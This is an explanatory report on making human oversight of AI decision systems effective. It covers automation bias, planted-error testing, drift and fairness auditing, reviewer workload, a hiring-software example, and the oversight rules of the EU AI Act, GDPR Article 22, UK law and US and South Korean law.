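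Reviewers who check only the cases a system flags will not find the errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in the main US food assistance programme. When the AI detected a smaller share of the errors, 17 jurisdictions could reach their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 could if they also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review.

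### Screens and procedures

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer should keep the answer from influencing what they notice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence in which three such measures failed. Judging first did not help the doctors with the failing heart-sound tool either.

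Showing reviewers the software's score selectively may work better. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes a large experiment by Noti and Chen in which people first estimated a defendant's risk. The software then showed its score only if it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's estimate. People did better than when they always saw the score. The method depends on accurate predictions of when the software's score is worse than the person's estimate, so it offers little protection if those predictions are poor. Recording first answers also lets the organisation see how often reviewers give up a correct view.

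Prompts for overseers to look for evidence against the AI's answer probably need to be specific. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, a general warning about discrimination made little difference. Even an effective warning might only make reviewers object more readily, whereas a specific check can help them tell right from wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which concerns AI judgement in science, recommends recalculating figures from the original inputs and quoting the evidence that shows where an answer goes wrong. A nurse, for example, could recalculate the dose from the patient's weight and kidney results.

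Organisations can also plant errors, as in the security screening described earlier. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to build and test software, suggests tracking the share of planted faults that reviewers catch over time. Small tests measure this share imprecisely. If a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 75 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 60 and 86 per cent. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and the organisation must remove any that reviewers miss before they affect anyone.

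The test should include missing information as well as false information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Human reviewers may have different weaknesses, but they can also easily overlook omissions.

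Litvak's results also show that a second reviewer is worth having when they don't share the first one's blind spots. If two people each miss 40 per cent of errors, both will miss only 16 per cent if their misses are unrelated, but still 40 per cent if their blind spots are the same. The second reviewer should therefore have different training or information and shouldn't see the first one's verdict. One breast-screening study applied this by adding AI as an independent third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. A second reviewer also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not measure, and each reviewer may check less carefully because they expect the other to catch errors.

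Requiring reasons for overrides helps the organisation find recurring faults, but it also makes accepting the AI's answer easier than overriding it. One remedy is to ask for an equally short reason for either decision. A loan officer reviewing the AI's refusal of a loan, for example, could name the document that supports or contradicts it. If the organisation reads only the reasons for overrides, it will miss the cases in which an officer should have overridden the system but did not.

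A stop control is easier to use if it has several settings. An overseer who can only shut down the whole system will wait for strong evidence, because a mistaken shutdown would be very disruptive. With smaller steps, the overseer could hold one case, then suspend the system for one group of patients, then turn it off for everyone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds that oversight requires meaningful alternatives. A nurse who rejects the software's dose needs a pharmacist to call or a standard dosing table to use.

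### Watching for drift and disparities

Overseers can look for signs of drift in the inputs, such as a growing share of blurred scans, and in the outputs, such as a falling average score. They can also watch for a rise in the share of cases the system refers to a person. None of these signs proves that accuracy has fallen, so someone also has to check a random sample of outputs against the right answers.

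Suppose a system is normally wrong 5 per cent of the time and an auditor checks 200 outputs a week. The auditor expects about ten errors and could raise an alarm at 20, a count that chance alone would produce only once in several years. If the error rate doubled to 10 per cent, the alarm would probably sound within about two weeks. If it rose to 7 per cent, the alarm would take three or four months on average. A larger sample or a running total would detect small changes sooner.

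The same records can reveal disparities if the auditor separates them by group. The overall error rate can stay at 5 per cent while errors become less common for most people and more common for a minority. The auditor should compare wrong rejections between groups as well as selection rates. The auditor should also check whether the system refers one group's cases more often, because those people may wait longer for an answer.

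Ordinary records often leave out the most important errors. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform but not how well the rejected applicants would have done, and a bank never finds out whether someone it refused a loan would have repaid it. Estimating how many rejections were wrong therefore requires a blind second assessment, like the one that helps to interpret an override rate.

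### A job that people can do well

Good tools are of little use to overseers who have only 15 seconds per case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with experience of marking student work had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. All four groups started by re-marking the answers themselves, which they later judged inefficient. Many participants felt frustrated, bored or useless.

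They then discussed better approaches and drew the screens they would have liked. Some wanted to see where the AI was least certain. Others wanted to focus on students just below the pass mark, where a wrong mark could do the most harm. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it tempted them to mark everything again.

Faas and colleagues used SMART, a psychological model of work, to turn these ideas into twelve points for designers. In this model, work should be stimulating, give people a sense of mastery and some autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands. For overseers, mastery includes understanding the AI and their own role, and seeing what their interventions achieve.

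These qualities can conflict with catching errors. Some participants wanted to check the answers that were easiest or most fun to mark, which may not be the ones with the worst mistakes. One group drew a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. The penguin might make the work more pleasant, but overseers would see a verdict on the answer before they had read it. The workshops did not measure whether any of the designs helped people find more errors, so they are better evidence of what makes the job unpleasant than of what makes oversight effective.

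A follow-up study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), tested some of these ideas in a real job. It followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments changed anything. After about two months, the researchers let them filter conversations and share interesting ones with each other, and the tutors liked both changes. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments. But the tutors still couldn't tell whether their later comments had any effect. No screen design could fix that, because somebody has to use the comments and tell the tutors what changed.

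Overseers also need feedback on outcomes, which the professionals in the hiring experiment asked for. A nurse who overrides a dose should find out whether the pharmacist agreed, and a recruiter should sometimes see an independent assessment of someone they rejected.

A reviewer's caseload has to be based on the time each case needs. If a system refers 200 cases a week and each takes 12 minutes, one reviewer would need a full 40-hour week, with no time for breaks, training or discussion. Managers who estimate the time from ordinary cases will set the quota too high, because a good referral rule sends reviewers the hard ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the usual review time with the time available and watching the length of the queue.

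Overseers should be trained on cases in which the system was wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends making sure that overriding the system does not harm overseers' careers when managers judge them by how many cases they process. Training should include correct outputs too, so that overseers learn to recognise faults and not just to object more often.

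The EDPS notes that overseers may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. A reviewer who expects three times as much blame for a wrong override as for letting an error through will override only when she is more than 75 per cent sure the system is wrong, so she will let through many outputs she thinks are probably mistakes. To avoid this, managers can judge whether her reasons were sound given what she knew, and treat careless acceptance as seriously as careless overriding.

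Overseers also need to practise without the AI, since they may have to take over when it fails. The evidence that doctors lose skill when they use AI is mixed, but regular practice lets an organisation check whether its own staff are losing skill. A radiology department could have radiologists read a random 5 per cent of scans unaided and show them the AI's result afterwards. The department could also use these scans to measure how well people do without the system.

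### Filling in a template for video interviews

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for organisations to describe the task, the AI system and its users, then who oversees the system and how. In one of their worked cases, an employer's software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview. The middle column below summarises their answers, and the last column adds details the employer would still have to settle.

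| Part of the template | Hiring case | What the employer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge how well applicants fit the job without unfairly marking anyone down. | How much worse it is to reject a suitable applicant than to interview an unsuitable one |
| AI system | It learned from 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound makes transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English. | Whether the earlier applicants' assessments were fair, and how the software handles stammers |
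| Real-time oversight | The hiring manager gets warnings about poor sound and transcription errors, and can ignore the score. | When the manager must watch the recording, and how much time this takes |
| Systemic oversight | A technician monitors performance and scores by group, and can stop the scoring. | The size of the weekly sample, the level that triggers an alarm, and who assesses applicants while the software is off |
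| Compliance oversight | Compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair, and can stop the scoring. | A deadline for their answer, and a way to reassess applicants already rejected |

Filling in the template reveals a conflict in the hiring manager's job: the manager has to fill posts quickly but must also slow down when a transcript looks unreliable. Gaube and colleagues mention the large number of applicants and limited time as a risk. If 300 people apply, the software flags a fifth of the recordings, and each takes 15 minutes to assess, the manager needs 15 hours. The employer should plan for those hours before it starts using the software.

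The warnings also need checking. Measuring transcription errors requires a correct transcript, so the software can only estimate its errors on a new recording. It may underestimate them for the people it transcribes worst. Each month, the technician could have someone transcribe a sample of recordings by hand, including some from people with different accents and speech impairments, and compare the results with the warnings.

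In the worked case, overseers use their training and discretion to decide when to intervene. This leaves room for judgement, but a busy manager and a cautious technician may respond differently to the same warning. The employer could set a minimum, such as watching every recording with a warning, and let overseers go further.

### Measuring whether oversight reduces harm

Overseers' own impressions are a poor measure of how well they oversee. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment in which people supervised a coding agent, distinguishes effective oversight, which means finding and fixing a planted fault, from how well people think they oversee the agent and what they visibly do to check it.

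The employer could take a random sample of 500 of last quarter's applicants and ask independent assessors to judge the recordings without seeing the scores or the manager's decisions. Suppose they conclude that the software alone would have made 60 wrong decisions, and that the manager corrected 30 of these but introduced 12 new errors, leaving 42. If the manager's changes were as likely to be wrong as right, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur less than one time in 100.

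Whether this reduced harm depends on the kind of error. Applicants are much better off if the 30 corrections saved suitable people from rejection and the 12 new errors only led to pointless interviews. They are worse off if the corrections only prevented pointless interviews and the new errors rejected suitable people. The employer should therefore count each kind of error separately and decide how to weigh them before it sees the results.

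To find out whether it would do better without the software, the employer needs managers to assess some applicants without seeing scores. Assigning applicants at random to be assessed with or without scores keeps the two groups comparable. Detecting a fall in wrong rejections from 10 to 6 per cent takes about 720 applicants in each group, by the formula used earlier for disparities between groups. A small employer could pool its data with other employers or ask the provider to run the test.

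The best measures follow what happens to people afterwards. In the Swedish trial, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one, which screening should have prevented or caught early. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20 per cent or more. Finding more cancers at screening would not have been enough to rule that out.

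Appeals provide further evidence, but their number alone can mislead. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also looking at how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether the same problem recurs. It suggests reading individual cases alongside the figures.

The employer should repeat the test when the provider updates the software, when the caseload rises and after overseers have used the system for several months. If the manager corrects no more errors than they introduce, the employer can send the manager different cases, allow more time or change the screen, and measure again. If nothing helps, the employer should stop counting the manager's review as a safeguard and decide whether the software is safe enough to use without that safeguard.

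## Laws that require human oversight

An employer may have to keep a manager overseeing an AI system even if the manager corrects no more errors than they introduce, because some laws require human oversight. The EU AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, and an organisation that oversees such a system badly breaches that duty. Data protection law in the EU and the UK places special restrictions on decisions with too little human involvement. An employer may therefore also want to keep the manager to avoid these restrictions, and making a poor review look like a good one may be enough to avoid them.

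### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

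Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The table applies them to the hiring manager whose software scores video interviews.

| Ability | What the hiring manager would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | To know that poor sound spoils transcripts, and to see when it has |
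| Remain aware of automation bias | To know that a low score may affect how the recording sounds |
| Interpret the output correctly | To know whether a score of 70 is a probability, a mark or a ranking |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | To be able to invite an applicant with a low score |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | To be able to pause the scoring and hold any rejections not yet sent |

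Most of this list concerns what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. The item on automation bias relates to self-control, but no item covers the overseer's intentions or how much time they have.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. These are areas where a mistake may do the most harm, because a false match can get someone arrested or turned away at a border.

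For other systems, Article 14 does not require anyone to be in the loop, and having someone on the loop may be enough. A company can therefore comply with Article 14 and still make decisions that count as solely automated under data protection law.

### Deployers' duties and the right to an explanation

Article 26 places duties on deployers as well as providers, because a well-designed override button doesn't help if a hospital gives its nurses no time to press it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.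 Employers must tell workers before using such a system at work.

"Support" could include enough time for each case, but Article 26 sets no minimum time and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. An applicant who learns a year later that the software mishandled stammers may find that the employer has deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

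In July 2026 the EU weakened the Act's more general duty on organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, so a hospital could not use the weaker rule to justify having an untrained nurse oversee such a system.

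Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used for hiring and credit scoring. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*.

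Article 86 does not use the word "solely", so it could help the translator even if a loan officer really considered her application. The right to an explanation that the Court of Justice upheld in the Dun & Bradstreet case would not help her then, because it concerns automated decisions. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the new right may have limited practical effect, since it applies only to high-risk systems and is secondary to the older one. Article 86 does apply only where EU law does not already provide the same right, but that still leaves the many decisions in which software advises and a person decides. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wants the explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision. Article 86 sets no deadline for providing them.

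### Later dates and missing standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The AI Act was due to impose them on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

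White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the postponement covers only part of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so people have formally had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that its credit software will not count as high-risk until December 2027.

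If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to its provider and deployers only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. A provider could therefore release hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version, and an employer who bought it in 2029 might have no duty under the Act to oversee it. Few providers leave their software unchanged for years, so the exemption's reach will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

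One reason the EU gave for the delay was that technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act once the EU has published the standard's reference. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

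*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the German standards body DIN, covers human oversight. Its contents list includes clauses on reaction times, overloaded overseers, cases where nobody could intervene in time, and how to keep the two people who verify a biometric match independent of each other. DIN took public comments until 7 October and charged at least €105.20 for a copy. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. The standards bodies would then deal with comments in the next version, so a flaw pointed out during the consultation could still be in the standard that companies follow.

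On 27 November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A standard on oversight should reflect what people who stammer or have been wrongly refused benefits know, but charging €105 for a draft does little to encourage them to comment. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has issued its own guideline on human oversight.

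### Human involvement as a threshold

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such a decision only when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

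A decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores made it harder to avoid the article this way. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could fulfil its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22, because the court looks at what determined the result. The EU's data protection authorities suggested in 2021 that qualified oversight could ensure compliance with Article 22. Both can be right, because an overseer who considers each case properly might satisfy both laws, but appointing an overseer doesn't show that they do this.

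The EU may relax Article 22. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, an employer with 5,000 applicants may struggle to show that automation is necessary when it could hire more people to read applications. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The existing Article 22 remains law until the Parliament and the member states agree.

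The UK has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK regulation with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.
- Article 22B restricts significant automated decisions that use sensitive data. They require explicit consent, or a contractual or legal basis together with a substantial public interest.
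- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. People must receive information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

UK organisations can therefore automate most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data, provided they offer the safeguards. The regulator's draft criteria for meaningful involvement determine which organisations must offer them, but ministers could change the test without a new Act of Parliament.

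### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 significant decisions a year. It could let software decide and offer a review to anyone who asks, have a person consider every case, or have someone click through the software's answers. If 5 per cent of people ask for a review, the staff time might look like this:

| Arrangement | Time per case | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
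| Someone clicks "confirm" on every decision | 10 seconds | 28 |
| Software decides, and staff review 500 cases on request | 30 minutes | 250 |
| Someone considers every case | 10 minutes | 1,667 |

Having a person click "confirm" on each decision without reviewing it is the cheapest form of oversight, but it protects nobody and doesn't meet the legal test. A regulator has to discover the failure, which is harder when the organisation's records show a person's name beside each decision.

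The temptation to misstate who decides is stronger under the EU's version. An organisation that cannot rely on a contract, a law or consent must not automate the decision, so its only lawful option takes 1,667 hours. In the UK, it can usually admit that the software decides and spend 250 hours. The UK's change may lead to more honest descriptions of who decides, but it also allows automated decisions that EU law would forbid.

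The AI Act largely avoids this problem because a high-risk system stays high-risk when a person is added. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines confirm this, since a person's involvement doesn't change the system's purpose.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it only checks a completed human assessment and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. An example might be software that looks for inconsistencies in marks a teacher has already given. The teacher may still defer to it and change a correct mark. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and no authority has to approve that decision before the system goes on sale, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption is not available for systems that profile people, which rules out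 most scoring of job applicants and borrowers.

### Rules in the United States and South Korea

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then notify people, explain the technology's use on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Having a human reviewer takes a business outside these rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitate a human decision, and dropping this gave businesses a reason to describe their software as merely advisory.

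Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, even when a person made the final choice. It allowed people to appeal an adverse decision and, where technically feasible, have a person review it. Lawmakers later postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has an oversight duty closer to the EU's. Companies that supply or use "high-impact" AI, in areas such as hiring, lending and healthcare, must have people manage and supervise it. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

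An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires US federal agencies to provide human oversight, operator training and a way to appeal when AI is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. The requirements apply even if a person already oversees the decision. Agencies had a year to bring each system into compliance or stop using it. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, so the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether to exempt it.

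### A bias that is hard to prove

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name any cognitive bias. They ask why the Act requires providers only to help overseers "remain aware" of the bias, when the aim is presumably to reduce it. A provider could read this as a duty to put a warning in the manual. A warning about discrimination made little difference in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, which suggests that a warning in the manual would achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires more, because its first paragraph says that oversight must be effective.

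Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the two parties that should have it. Automation bias depends on the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls, but also on workload, fatigue and accountability, which the deployer controls. Article 14 mentions the bias, while Article 26 only requires deployers to provide training and support. They think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that a hospital would also have to act on the causes it controls. This seems the better reading, since otherwise the Act would regulate the warning on the nurse's screen but not the 15 seconds she has to read it.

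The Act does not mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. Providers might therefore design systems that encourage overseers to object too often, and deployers and affected people would bear the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as decisions don't shift to machines. That choice is easier to defend for radiologists, who followed wrong advice in the mammogram experiment, than for the hiring professionals, who mostly ignored the software and may have been less accurate as a result.

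Proving automation bias in court would be difficult, because a case usually concerns one decision or a few. Suppose an attentive overseer lets through 20 per cent of wrong outputs and a biased one 50 per cent, and a court begins by thinking each equally likely. One missed error raises the probability of bias only to 71 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.7). If the overseer missed ten of twenty wrong outputs, the probability would be about 99 per cent. But someone would first have to establish which outputs were wrong, and people may disagree about that when the issue is fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier note that in legal proceedings the only check on whether a ruling was right is another legal procedure.

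Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive, so they expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the conditions of oversight. An expert could look at the training, the screen and the time stamps on each decision. Time stamps like Cigna's would be persuasive evidence that nobody considered a case, but it is harder to prove why a reviewer who spent ten minutes on a case agreed with the software.

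A company that plants errors to test its human overseers gets the best evidence available of how well they catch mistakes, but a claimant might use that evidence against it. Unless the rules require such tests or treat their absence as a failing, companies that don't test avoid this legal risk because they have no results to disclose.

### The case for open-ended standards

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias instead of fixing a list of remedies. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with the evidence. A fixed list written a few years ago might well have required overseers to judge each case before seeing the AI's answer, a method that did not help the doctors in the heart-sound experiment. Clinics would then have had to keep using it until a committee revised the standard.

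An open-ended standard also has drawbacks. A small provider may not know which of several conflicting studies to follow, and a larger one can pick the study that suits its product. An inspector would have to judge the research as well as the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a simpler alternative, a checklist verified by psychologists. They also suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the expense.

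The draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, separate from its clause on awareness. A test with planted errors would make the open-ended approach easier to enforce. The standard could specify what a company must measure, such as the share of wrong outputs its overseers catch, and let the company choose the remedy. An inspector could then check the result without having to resolve psychologists' disagreements about automation bias.

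Measuring fairness may require sensitive data. The July 2026 amendment now lets deployers of high-risk systems use data such as ethnic origin, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data would not be enough, then restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The amendment does not require them to look for bias.

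### Who can complain

The law firm Steptoe explains that, under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think an organisation has broken the rules can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products. Complainants need not be personally affected, so they could include a worker, a competitor or a campaign group. Breaching the oversight duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The fine goes to the state and does not provide a remedy for the person affected, such as a rejected job applicant.

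Data protection law is more useful to that applicant, who can complain to the data protection authority, take the organisation to court and claim compensation for harm. But it protects them only if the decision was solely automated or the organisation broke another data protection rule. An applicant whose manager read everything and deferred to a bad score may have a stronger case under the AI Act, which covers the quality of the oversight.

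Different authorities may also deal with different causes of automation bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. National authorities remain responsible for most of the organisations that use these systems. If a confusing screen and an impossible workload led a recruiter to accept wrong scores, the AI Office might investigate the provider while a national authority investigated the employer. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the office has four months to state whether it will.

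In October 2026, a legal consultant told a conference that member states were still setting up some of the national authorities, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026). Until December 2027, job applicants in the EU who are wrongly rejected by hiring software will have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.
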